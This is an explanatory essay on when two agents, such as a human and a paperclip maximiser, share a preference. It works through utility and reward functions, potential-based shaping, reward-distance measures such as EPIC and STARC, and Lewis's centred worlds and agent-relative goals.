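# Whether agents with different goals share a preference, and how an artificial agent's preferences are defined

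## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

A preference is a ranking of alternatives as better or worse that influences what an agent chooses. Philosophers and economists attribute preferences to people, firms and animals, and artificial intelligence researchers attribute them to computer programs. It is usually easy to say that two agents prefer different things, but much harder to say what the difference consists in or what would have to be true for them to prefer the same thing.

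Suppose a human and a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an artificial agent whose only goal is for there to be more paperclips, each have a coil of wire. A hospital needs wire to repair its generator. The human gives the hospital the coil, while the maximiser bends its own into paperclips. An exact copy of the maximiser, running the same program, also has a coil. The example resembles, on a smaller scale, one in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), where four billion people have a fatal disease and the only cure is a substance that humans can produce only by working with a paperclip maximiser. The same substance can also be used to make paperclips.

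Almost everyone would say that the human and the maximiser have different preferences, and that the maximiser and its copy have the same one. Yet the human and the maximiser both want wire, and under some descriptions of its aim the maximiser will fight its own copy for a coil of it. Whether these facts matter to the question depends on what a preference is and what it is about.

### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas "good" or "desired" describes one thing alone. For example, the human prefers a working generator to a box of paperclips. Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science's *What Are Preferences?*, a page of course notes, gives the textbook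 conditions that such a ranking must be complete (of any two alternatives, the agent ranks at least one as high as the other), transitive (if a ranks at least as high as b, and b as c, then a ranks at least as high as c) and reflexive (everything ranks at least as high as itself). A paperclip maximiser meets these conditions trivially because it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips. People often don't meet them; the Stanford entry describes someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. The human's ranking may therefore have gaps where the maximiser's has none, which makes the two harder to compare.

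An outcome is a way things could turn out, described as finely as the agent's ranking needs. "The hospital repairs its generator tonight" is an outcome, but "wire" is not. Economists commonly write preferences as rankings of bundles of goods, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. The human and the maximiser would both trade a crate of bricks for a coil of wire, but they want the wire for different purposes.

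A goal is something an agent tries to bring about. It is final if the agent seeks it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent seeks it as a means to something else. For the maximiser, making more paperclips is a final goal and keeping the coil is an instrumental one. Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any final goal could be combined with almost any level of intelligence. His examples are making paperclips, counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the digits of pi. If he is right, the maximiser could understand hospitals perfectly well and still make the same choice.

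A utility function assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. Suppose the human assigns 10 to the hospital getting the coil, 1 to the coil staying in a drawer and 0 to losing it. A courier has an 80% chance of delivering the coil and otherwise loses it. Sending the coil has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, while leaving it in the drawer has a utility of 1, so the human sends it.

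The course notes list two further conditions that a ranking must meet to be represented by numbers of this kind. Continuity requires that, for a best, a middling and a worst outcome, the agent finds some gamble between the best and the worst exactly as good as getting the middling one for certain. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same chance of the same third option does not change how the agent ranks them.

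Even where the numbers exist, they are not unique. If we double each of the human's numbers and add 3, they become 23, 5 and 3. Sending is then worth 19 and the drawer 5, but the human's choices stay the same, here and in every other gamble. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, make the general point that choices fix the function only up to positive affine transformations, which multiply it by a positive constant and add any constant. Two agents can therefore have different numbers and the same preference. A larger number for one agent than for another also does not mean that the first wants the wire more; most economists would reject the comparison.

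An epistemic state is what an agent knows and believes at a given moment, though some writers use the term more broadly for everything about the agent's mind. The human's epistemic state includes the belief that the generator is broken. Preferences lead to action only in combination with an epistemic state. In Dietrich and List's opening example, Franz leaves his office for Starbucks because he wants a coffee and believes that Starbucks has coffee and the office has none. Without that belief, he would stay at his desk, though his preference would be the same.

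A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can be in. "If a hospital asks for the wire, hand it over; otherwise leave it in the drawer" is part of a policy. Source code is the text of a program's instructions. The maximiser's source code might contain a routine that scores each possible plan by the number of paperclips it would yield and carries out the highest-scoring plan.

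These last three terms are easy to confuse. Suppose the maximiser learns that the hospital will give ten coils for one, and its copy does not. The maximiser hands over its coil, while the copy bends its own. Their actions differ because their epistemic states differ. They still have the same source code and the same policy, because a policy specifies what to do whether or not the news arrives.

### Choices or states of mind

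There are two long-standing views of what it means to say that an agent has a preference. Behaviourists hold that a preference is a pattern in choices. On this view, saying that the human prefers the hospital to have the wire summarises what the human does, or would do, when the option comes up. Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of mind that causes the choices. Behaviourism has mostly died out in psychology, but it survives in economics, where Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 for what they called "mindless economics". They held that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.

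Dietrich and List defend mentalism, relying heavily on an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest is offered a large, a medium and a small apple. At home he would take the largest, but here he takes the medium one out of politeness. When only the medium and the small apple are left, he takes the small one. No ranking of apples fits both choices, because he picks medium over small in the first and small over medium in the second. Perhaps he ranks apples together with the circumstances of taking them, or perhaps he ranks apples by size and a rule of manners overrides the ranking. We can't tell which from his choices alone, but Dietrich and List think there is still a fact about which explanation is correct. Someone could ask the guest, or watch him in situations where the explanations lead to different predictions. The maximiser that sells its coil for ten is a similar case,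 because anyone who saw only the handover would think it was as kind as the human.

Dietrich and List separate two claims that are both called "revealed preference". One is that choices are the only evidence economists may use. The other is that only choices exist, and preferences are just a way of keeping track of them. A mentalist can accept the first claim and reject the second, much as a physicist accepts that the evidence for electrons consists of traces in a cloud chamber but still believes that electrons exist. Dietrich and List argue that economics is a normal science, and that in any normal science one provisionally accepts as real whatever the best theories cannot do without. The best theories of decision contain something that plays the role of a preference, so they conclude that preferences are real, unless there is independent reason to doubt the theories.

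The phrase "plays the role of" may not separate a preference from behaviour. Dietrich and List rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role, which for a preference is to motivate action. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a reply to them, argues that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs, and that no sharp line separates the mentalist from the behaviourist. The objection has some force, because if a preference is whatever turns circumstances into actions in a certain way, a full description of the circumstances and actions seems to leave little else to describe. Functionalists can answer that the role includes relations among inner states, such as how a preference combines with a belief, and that two agents could match in every action but differ in those relations.

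When the agents are people, we can often set the dispute aside. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, in which Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. An observer who sees a stranger give wire to a hospital has some basis for guessing the state behind the act, because the observer has similar states. The guess may still be wrong, as with the dinner guest.

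Bostrom allows that a highly intelligent artificial system might contain nothing that clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires. Two programs could have the same policy but choose their actions differently. One predicts how many paperclips each plan would yield and picks the plan that yields the most. The other looks up its action in a table that covers every possible situation, without ranking anything. A behaviourist must say that the two programs have the same preference. A mentalist may say that only the planner has one, and a functionalist will want to know more about how the table works. This question doesn't arise for humans, because no human chooses every action from such a table.

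According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some mentalists hold that humans and perhaps higher animals have preferences, but that machines, plants and institutions do not, though their behaviour may look like choice. On that view the human and the maximiser cannot have different preferences, because only the human has any. Functionalists hold that preferences are whatever plays a certain part in producing behaviour, so a machine can have them in the same sense as a person. The definition at the head of this section is closest to the functionalist view, since it requires a ranking that helps determine what the agent chooses and does not specify whether the agent is conscious of that ranking.

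Unlike people, programs also have source code that one can read, copy exactly and compare. Dietrich and List's argument about brains gives a reason to hesitate before locating a program's preference in that code. To explain why a cat turns up in the kitchen at mealtimes, it is far more useful to say that the cat wants food and believes there is food in the kitchen than to trace its nerve signals. If the food moves to the living room, the first explanation is easy to adjust, but adjusting the second is hopeless. Many different arrangements of nerves could support the same want. By the same reasoning, many different programs could support the same preference, and a line-by-line comparison of their code might turn up many differences that have nothing to do with it.

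### Four candidate meanings of "same preference"

With the terms in place, there are at least four things that someone could mean by saying that two agents have the same preference.

- **Same ranking:** whichever two outcomes one compares, both agents put them in the same order.
- **Same want, each for itself:** each agent wants for itself what the other wants for itself, as when two people each want to be warm.
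- **Same verdict:** for every epistemic state, the two agree on what should be done in it.
- **Same program:** the two run the same source code.

The human, the maximiser and the copy are enough to distinguish some of these. Two more cases distinguish the rest. The first is a rival maximiser with the same final goal, which another firm wrote from scratch in a different programming language. The second is a variant of the original pair in which each machine counts only the paperclips it bends itself.

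| Pair | Same ranking | Same want, each for itself | Same verdict | Same program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and maximiser | No | Yes, for some wants | No | No |
| Maximiser and exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximiser and rival maximiser | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two copies, each counting only its own paperclips | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

If a thief is about, the human wants to keep the human's coil and the maximiser wants to keep the maximiser's. The answer is "yes" because they share a preference in the sense in which two people can both want to be warm. This test compares one want at a time, so agents can pass it even if they would disagree about nearly everything else. It also does not distinguish final wants from instrumental ones.

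The rival maximiser matches the original on every test except the comparison of code. Both rank outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, and they agree about what an agent in any given state should do. They might still act differently occasionally, if a fault in one firm's program makes it miscalculate and pick the worse of two plans. They would still pass the test of verdicts, because that test concerns what an agent should do, and an agent can fail to act on its own verdict.

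The last row has a precedent in Yudkowsky's dilemma, where the maximiser values only the paperclips in its own universe. Two such machines with identical code, each in a different universe, would rank some outcomes in opposite ways. The wire example shows the same result on a smaller scale. If the original and the copy have one spare coil between them, each ranks the outcome where it gets the coil above the outcome where the other does.

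Whether these two copies agree depends on which question they are asked. Both answer that a machine in exactly this state should start bending the wire it holds. But when asked what the other machine should do, each answers that the other should give up its wire.

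## When two agents rank outcomes alike

The simplest of the four tests is whether two agents put every pair of outcomes in the same order. The maximiser and its rival pass it because both rank outcomes by the number of paperclips. But many choices are between options with uncertain results, and two agents that rank every outcome alike can still rank those options differently.

### Rankings of outcomes and rankings of gambles

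A courier could lose a coil of wire (A), the coil could stay in a drawer (B), or it could reach the hospital (C). One person's utility function, u, assigns these outcomes 0, 0.4 and 1. Another person's, v, assigns them 0, 0.6 and 1. Both people rank C above B and B above A.

Suppose the courier has a 50% chance of delivering the coil and otherwise loses it. Sending the coil then has an expected utility of 0.5 for both people. The person with u sends it, because 0.5 is more than 0.4, while the person with v leaves it in the drawer, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. They disagree even though they have the same beliefs about the courier. They would disagree about any courier whose chance of success is between 40% and 60%, and agree outside that range.

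Positive affine transformations leave every choice the same, so u and 3u + 2 represent the same preference. A classic result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that no other transformations do this. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on comparing reward functions, states the result for a finite set of outcomes. If two utility functions rank all gambles over the outcomes alike, one must be a positive affine transformation of the other. No such transformation turns u into v. Both functions assign 0 to A and 1 to C, so the transformation would have to multiply by 1 and add 0, which leaves B at 0.4.

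Setting A to 0 and C to 1 is a choice of scale, like choosing the zero and the unit for temperature. The agent's preferences then determine the number for B, which is the chance of success at which the agent is indifferent between sending the coil and keeping it. That chance is 40% for u and 60% for v.

Which ranking has to match depends on the options the agents may face. If every option has a certain result, u and v lead to the same choices, and it seems reasonable to say that the two people share a preference. If some options are gambles, u and v can lead to different choices. The same is true of the maximiser and its rival. Suppose the original's utility is the number of paperclips and the rival's is the square root of that number, so that they rank all outcomes alike. Both are offered either 100 paperclips for certain or a coin toss between 225 and none. The original takes the toss,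 which has an expected utility of 112.5 for it, against 100 for the certain option. The rival takes the certain 100, which has a utility of 10 for it, against an expected 7.5 for the toss. Two such machines would also fail the test of verdicts, because they disagree about what an agent offered this choice should do.

Reward models, which are programs that researchers train to predict people's preferences, can put options in the right order without learning how far apart the options' utilities are. *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore proposes a separate measure of how well a reward model has learned these distances. The utility functions that researchers fit to the choices of language models can have the same problem.

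### Reward functions and shaping

Many artificial agents have a reward function instead of a utility function over outcomes. The agent moves through an environment made up of states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to the step in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its discounted rewards. The value J of a policy is its expected return.

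A reward function therefore ranks policies much as a utility function ranks gambles, with trajectories in place of outcomes. *ARMS* (2026) proves that two reward functions that put all trajectories in the same order have the same optimal policies if the environment is deterministic. The courier example shows that this can fail when the environment is not deterministic. If u and v are the returns of the coil's three possible histories, they put the histories in the same order but make different actions optimal.

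Some large changes to a reward function, on the other hand, make no difference to which policies are best. The best known is potential-based shaping. We choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a robot can be in a workshop or a hospital, and at each step it either stays or moves. Each step earns a reward of 1 if it ends in the hospital and 0 if it ends in the workshop. Let γ be 0.5, and let the potential be 0 for the workshop and 4 for the hospital.

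| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop to workshop | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Workshop to hospital | 1 | 1 + 2 − 0 = 3 |
| Hospital to hospital | 1 | 1 + 2 − 4 = −1 |
| Hospital to workshop | 0 | 0 + 0 − 4 = −4 |

A robot that starts in the workshop gets the same return from the original and shaped rewards in each of the cases below, so the shaped reward of −1 for each step it stays in the hospital doesn't mean that it dislikes being there. If it goes to the hospital and stays, the original return is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and the shaped return is 3 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 2. If it goes back and forth forever, both returns are 4/3. If it never leaves the workshop, both are 0.

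Potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged because the added terms cancel. Each step adds γ times the potential Φ of the state where it ends, and the next step subtracts the same amount after discounting. Over an infinite trajectory, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the policy doesn't affect that state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999, that such shaping preserves the optimal policies. Conversely, an added reward that preserves them for every environment and original reward must be potential-based, apart from rescaling and constant shifts.

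Shaping does not preserve every comparison, though. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that for two distributions of trajectories with different starting points, some potential reverses their order. In the robot example, starting in the hospital and staying there is better than starting in the workshop and staying there under the original rewards (a return of 2 against 0), but worse under the shaped rewards (−2 against 0). The two reward functions rank the robot's options from either place identically, but they rank the starting places differently. Whether they express the same preference depends on whether the alternatives include different starting places.

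Besides shaping and rescaling, another change to a reward function also preserves the ranking of policies. Suppose a courier has an 80% chance of delivering a coil. Sending the coil could earn 10 on delivery and 0 on loss, or 8 either way, and the ranking would be the same because the expected reward is 8 in both cases. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, since it moves reward between the possible next states without changing the average. It is harmless only while the probabilities stay the same. If the courier delivered half the time, the expected reward would be 5 under the first scheme and still 8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof that, in a given environment, two reward functions put all policies in the same order exactly when shaping, positive rescaling and redistribution can turn one into the other.

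### How far apart two reward functions are

Two agents rarely match exactly, so it would be useful to measure how far apart their preferences are. The straight-line distance between their reward functions, treated as lists of numbers, is a poor measure. In the robot example, R and 100R are about 140 apart even though they order all policies identically, while the distance between 0.01R and −0.01R, which order all policies in opposite ways, is less than 0.03.

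Another method is to train an agent on each reward function and compare what the agents do. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this is expensive and that it mixes up two questions. If the trained agents differ, the fault may lie with the training and not with the rewards. If they behave alike, their rewards may still differ about situations that never came up. (The fact that different rewards can produce the same behaviour also limits attempts to recover a reward function by watching an agent, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss.)

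Gleave and colleagues instead compare the reward functions directly, with a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It has two steps. The first, canonicalisation, converts each reward function into a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E is an average, and S, S′ and A are two states and an action drawn independently at random. The formula starts with the reward for a step, adds γ times the average reward for leaving the state where the step ends, subtracts the average reward for leaving the state where the step begins, and subtracts γ times the average reward overall.

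We can check this on the robot's step from the workshop to the hospital, drawing each state with probability 0.5. Under the original rewards, the average is 0.5 for leaving the workshop, for leaving the hospital and overall, so the canonical reward is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5. Under the shaped rewards, the averages are 1.5, −2.5 and −0.5 respectively, so the canonical reward is 3 − 1.25 − 1.5 + 0.25 = 0.5. Under both functions, every step that ends in the hospital has a canonical reward of 0.5, and every step that ends in the workshop has a canonical reward of −0.5.

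The second step of EPIC compares the two canonical forms by their Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between them over a chosen distribution of steps. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the distance between R and 100R is 0. The distance between R and −R is 1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two reward functions limits regret, which is what an agent loses, by its own reward function, if it follows the policy optimal for the other. The regret is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the distance. ‖R‖ is the size of the agent's reward function, treated as a list of numbers, and K grows as the chosen distribution gives worse coverage of the steps the two optimal policies take. The bound applies even to untested environments.

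EPIC can guarantee this much because it covers every combination of states, including steps that can't happen. This is a problem when the reward function is learned. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. No such step occurs in the training data, so the learned reward for it is likely to be arbitrary, but EPIC still includes it in the average.

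Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), keeps both steps but draws the next states from a model of the environment, so it averages over places the robot could reach, or nearly reach. In two simulated settings, one with several agents navigating and one with a robotic arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. However, the distance is now specific to a particular environment.

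Skalse and colleagues also object to DARD, because the transformed reward function may rank policies differently from the original and because impossible steps can still affect the result. In their counterexample, an agent cycles through three states in a fixed order whatever it does. Two reward functions give 0 for every step in the cycle and differ only on steps that never happen. Every policy earns 0 under both, yet the DARD distance between the two functions is greater than 0.

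They propose STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances computed in three steps. First, we canonicalise each reward function to remove both shaping and redistribution. One way to do this is to fix any policy π, work out V(s), the expected return from each state s under π, and replace the reward for a step with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the states S′ that the action might lead to. For the robot, with a policy that stays or moves at random, this again gives 0.5 and −0.5. Second, we normalise each result by dividing it by its size, which removes differences in scale. A result that is 0 everywhere is left as it is. Third, we measure the distance between the two results, for instance with the straight-line distance that was misleading at the start. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

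### Soundness and completeness

What should we demand of such a distance when it isn't 0? Skalse and colleagues suggest two conditions. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever the second agent ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is how much the first agent loses in a move from π₁ to π₂ that the second agent would accept. The bracket is the difference between the best and worst outcomes any policy can achieve for the first agent. If the distance is sound and small, the first agent can lose only a small share of that difference in any such move.

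Conversely, a distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some change of policy that the second agent would accept lowers J₁ by at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). The distance must also be 0 if neither agent prefers any policy to another. Completeness rules out a large distance between agents who would hardly ever harm each other.

All STARC distances are both sound and complete. Any other distance with both properties differs from them only by a factor that can vary within fixed limits.

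EPIC is neither. It is not sound because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out on average in the actual environment. Two agents whose real stakes are small and exactly opposed can then have almost identical reward functions. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds, but it grows with the size of the reward function, so it is too loose here to be of much use.

The failure of completeness is more surprising. Skalse and colleagues prove that any distance built like EPIC, which removes shaping and scale but not redistribution, separates some reward functions that order policies identically in every environment. Their example needs only two states. One action in state 1 is the only thing that earns anything. Under the first function it earns 1 if the agent remains in state 1 and a small positive amount, say 0.1, if it ends up in state 2. Under the second function the two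 amounts are the other way round. However likely each result is, both functions favour policies that take the action more often and sooner, and they agree about every pair of policies. Yet no combination of shaping and rescaling turns one into the other, so the EPIC distance between them is greater than 0. (This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem. That theorem is about changes that must be safe for every reward function, and this change is safe only for some.)

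In this example, no environment would reveal a difference, so one can't defend EPIC by saying that it was meant to work across environments and that a distance tied to one environment misses what would happen in another. That defense is a fair reply to some of the other criticism.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation with regret of 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same kind of normalisation. Estimates from samples are less accurate. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between a reward function and a shaped version of it was about 0.9, although the true distance is 0. Noise probably inflated all the estimates, but they were still in the expected order, with the exact opposite of the original function farthest away at about 1.7.

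Researchers have since worked mostly on making the distances usable. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but an agent that moves one square at a time can take fewer than 400 of them. EPIC and DARD do badly when most steps are missing from the sample, and Nyanhongo and colleagues argue that STARC can take nearly as much computation as the training it is meant to avoid. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the canonical form to handle the missing steps. In their experiments, rewards from the same agent came out more alike under SRRD than under the earlier distances, and rewards from different agents came out less alike.

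*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines four methods that revise a reward function over repeated rounds. On simulated robot tasks, all four produced reward functions much closer to the benchmark's own than chance would, but further rounds didn't bring them any closer. Closeness also didn't predict how well the trained robots scored. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and score was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on the other, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on single tasks. This is compatible with the theory, because the regret bound only limits the worst case when the distance is small. But it suggests that a moderate distance is little help in predicting how differently two agents will perform.

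### Agreement about some of the alternatives

Gleave and colleagues describe a user who ranks three states A > B > C and an agent that has learned A > C > B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

The human and the maximiser could easily be in this position. In outcome A, ten coils arrive, enough for the hospital and for many paperclips. In B and C there is only one coil, which goes to the hospital in B and becomes paperclips in C. Suppose the human's utilities for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the maximiser's are 2, 0 and 1. Both will work to bring about A, and an observer who saw only that would have no reason to think they wanted different things.

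With the three outcomes weighted equally, the Pearson distance between these utilities is 0.5, compared with about 0.11 for the two people who disagreed about the courier. The distance between the human and the maximiser falls to 0 if we compare only A and B, or only A and C, and rises to 1, the maximum, if we compare only B and C.

The environment matters in the same way. Gleave and colleagues imagine one where the next state is random regardless of the agent's action. If rewards don't depend directly on actions, every policy has the same expected return, and regret is always 0. No distance can therefore guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. A STARC distance computed for this environment would be 0 between any two such agents, including the human and the maximiser, because neither would rank one policy above another.

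## When two agents want the same thing, each for itself

In a story told by Immanuel Kant, King Francis I of France pledged to the Emperor Charles V that he wanted whatever his brother Charles wanted. Both wanted Milan. Kant used the story to argue that wanting happiness does not by itself bring people into harmony, because each person wants his own welfare and so their wills have different objects.

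The joke works because the two kings do, in a sense, want the same thing. Each wants Milan for himself. But they rank the possible outcomes of a war over Milan in opposite orders, so they fail the test of ranking outcomes alike. To state exactly what they have in common, we need a more careful account of what a want is about.

### Centred worlds

Many philosophers hold that what someone believes or wants is a proposition, and they represent a proposition as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The belief that snow is white corresponds to the set of worlds in which snow is white. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argues that sets of worlds aren't enough. He imagines two gods, one who lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and another who lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know exactly which world they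 live in, and so know every true proposition about it, but neither knows which of the two gods he is.

Desire works the same way. Suppose both gods want their world to be exactly as it is, but neither cares which god he is. If one came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want more than he did before. But there would be no further proposition for him to want, because he already wanted every proposition that is true at his world and none that is false there.

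Lewis concludes that the object of a want is a property the agent wants to have, such as living on the tallest mountain. W. V. Quine considered nearly the same proposal but did not finally adopt it. Suppose a dog is chasing a cat, and the cat wants to get onto a roof. Some possible worlds contain two such cats, one safe on a roof and the other in the dog's jaws. We can say whether the cat wants or fears such a world only once we mark one of the two cats as the one whose position is in question. A possible world together with a marked individual is a centred world. The cat wants the centred worlds whose marked cat is on a roof, and fears those whose marked cat is in the dog's jaws.

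According to Lewis, accepting this changes decision theory only in that agents assign probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of worlds. In his example, an amnesiac lost in a library knows that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, one at Stanford, where the way out is down, and the other at Harvard, where the way out is up. A world in which both men go down is good for him if he is the man at Stanford and bad if he is the man at Harvard, so he could not decide what to do from a single utility for that world.

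Let u(w) be the utility of a world w, and u(w, i) the utility of being individual i in w. For the two kings, u(w, i) might look like this:

| | Francis holds Milan | Charles holds Milan |
|---|---|---|
| Being Francis | 1 | 0 |
| Being Charles | 0 | 1 |

Both kings can accept the whole table, because it means only that it is good to be the one who holds Milan. Francis knows that he is Francis, so he ranks worlds by the first row. Charles ranks them by the second, so the two kings get opposite rankings from the same function.

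As long as Francis knows who he is, we can't learn anything about his second row from his choices. That row would matter if he lost his memory. *Selfless Desires* (Nolan 2005) describes two amnesiacs, D and E, who wake up in identical hospital wards and hear that D faces hours of painful surgery while E will recover easily. Each hopes that he is not D. They share this desire, but only E's is satisfied.

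Lewis's argument about belief supports saying that Francis and Charles share a want. A madman named Heimson believes that he is David Hume. Hume believed the same thing, and he was right. If the object of their belief were a proposition, it would be either true or false at the world they both inhabit, so they would both be right or both be wrong. Lewis still says that they believe the same thing, because Heimson's head might match Hume's in every way relevant to what he believes, and Lewis thinks the main reason to assign objects to beliefs is to describe what goes on in people's heads and how it leads them to act. He concludes that what they both believe is true of Hume but not of Heimson. Similarly, saying that Francis and Charles share a want explains why both raise armies, and why either would stop if he got the city.

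John Perry, whose work Lewis builds on, gives each belief two objects. One is a pair of an individual and a property, here Heimson and being Hume. The other is a rule that takes any believer and returns the pair of that believer and being Hume. Heimson shares the rule with Hume. If Heimson convinces his psychiatrist that he is Hume, he shares the pair with the psychiatrist. Lewis finds the scheme needlessly complicated but accepts that both are legitimate kinds of agreement. Wants can be shared in the same two ways. Francis shares a rule with Charles, since each wants Milan for himself, and a pair with a loyal courtier who wants Francis to have Milan.

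### Sharing a want and sharing a ranking

The two kinds of agreement can come apart in either direction.

| | Same ranking of worlds | Different rankings of worlds |
|---|---|---|
| **Same u(w, i)** | Two maximisers that each count every paperclip | Francis and Charles |
| **Different u(w, i)** | Francis and his courtier | The human and the maximiser |

The courtier's function gives 1 to every centred world in which Francis holds Milan, no matter who is marked. For the case of being Charles and holding Milan, Francis's function gives 1 and the courtier's gives 0. Neither man thinks he is Charles, so this difference doesn't affect what they do, and they support the same army. If both lost their memories, Francis would hope to be the king who holds Milan, while the courtier would still hope that Francis holds it.

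The maximisers' function assigns the same value to everyone in a world, because the number of paperclips doesn't depend on who is counting. Such a goal is agent-neutral. A goal is agent-relative if u(w, i) depends on i, as with wanting to hold Milan oneself. Ayars and Rosen (2021), in *Noncognitivism and agent-centered norms*, draw the same distinction between norms, though they say "agent-centred" where others say "agent-relative". A norm that everyone should ensure promises are kept gives us all the same goal, whereas a norm that everyone should keep her own promises gives each of us a different goal and doesn't imply that you should care whether your neighbour keeps hers.

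Their main example of an agent-centred norm is rational egoism, the view that everyone should do what is best for herself. It raises a problem for philosophers who think that a judgement about what someone should do expresses a preference. Suppose Tom and Harry are in a race, and winning would be best for each. An egoist thinks that Tom should win and that Harry should win. If these judgements are preferences about what happens, the egoist prefers Tom winning to Harry winning, and also prefers Harry winning to Tom winning.

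James Dreier treats such preferences as preferences between properties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Centered Teleology* puts it, an egoist prefers that Smith does well if she is Smith, and that Jones does well if she is Jones. Dreier says that all egoists have the same preferences in this sense. Ayars and Rosen compare this to the sense in which Snow White and the Wicked Queen share a belief when each thinks she is the fairest in the land. They find it a little strained to say that beliefs are shared in this way, but less so for wants, because all the runners in a race want to win.

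Two agents can have the same u(w, i) and still disagree about what everyone should do. Ayars and Rosen contrast the egoist with an egomaniac, Alan, who thinks everyone should do what is best for Alan. Dreier distinguishes them by their preferences, since the egoist wants to win and the egomaniac wants Alan to win. But suppose Alan wakes up with no memory of who he is. He still thinks everyone should serve him, but he no longer has a special interest in Alan. He wants to do well himself, just as the egoist does. The difference between them now seems to lie in what they think other people should do, which a preference about one's own position doesn't capture. The two could therefore pass the test of wanting the same thing, each for itself, but fail the test of verdicts.

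### Worlds without the agent

A centred world needs someone at its centre, but Nolan objects that we also have preferences about worlds in which we never exist. Many people would prefer that the Axis had lost the Second World War even if it meant they were never born. Nolan would much rather his parents had lived happily without children than that someone had murdered them before his conception. He doesn't exist in either of those worlds, so u(w, i) has no value for them when i is Nolan.

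On Lewis's account, wanting the Axis to lose amounts to wanting to live in a world where the Axis loses. He accepts that a crusader who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery is then something like a snob who wants to live in a better part of town. Nolan calls the want that Lewis attributes to the crusader "cosmic squeamishness", and thinks that real humanitarians instead want there to be no avoidable misery, whether or not they are around to see it. Two people could agree about every world that contains them and still disagree about whether, in worlds without them, an Axis victory would be worse than an Axis defeat.

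Wants of this kind can show up in what people regret or celebrate, and occasionally in what they do, even though anyone making a decision already exists. Nolan's character Sadsack, for example, wants most of all never to have existed. If a swindler claimed to have a time machine and offered to erase Sadsack's existence for a fee, we would predict that Sadsack is more likely than most people to pay. Nolan still grants that Lewis's model is good enough for many purposes.

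A simple repair is to add a number for each world with nobody marked. For a maximiser that counts every paperclip, it is obvious what the number should be. For Francis it isn't. His wish to hold Milan doesn't settle who should hold it in a world where he was never born, so he may have no preference about that, or he may have one for some unrelated reason. An agent-relative goal can therefore leave gaps in the ranking of worlds that an agent-neutral goal would fill. (Switching a machine off doesn't create such a gap. The machine existed for part of that world's history, so we can still mark it.)

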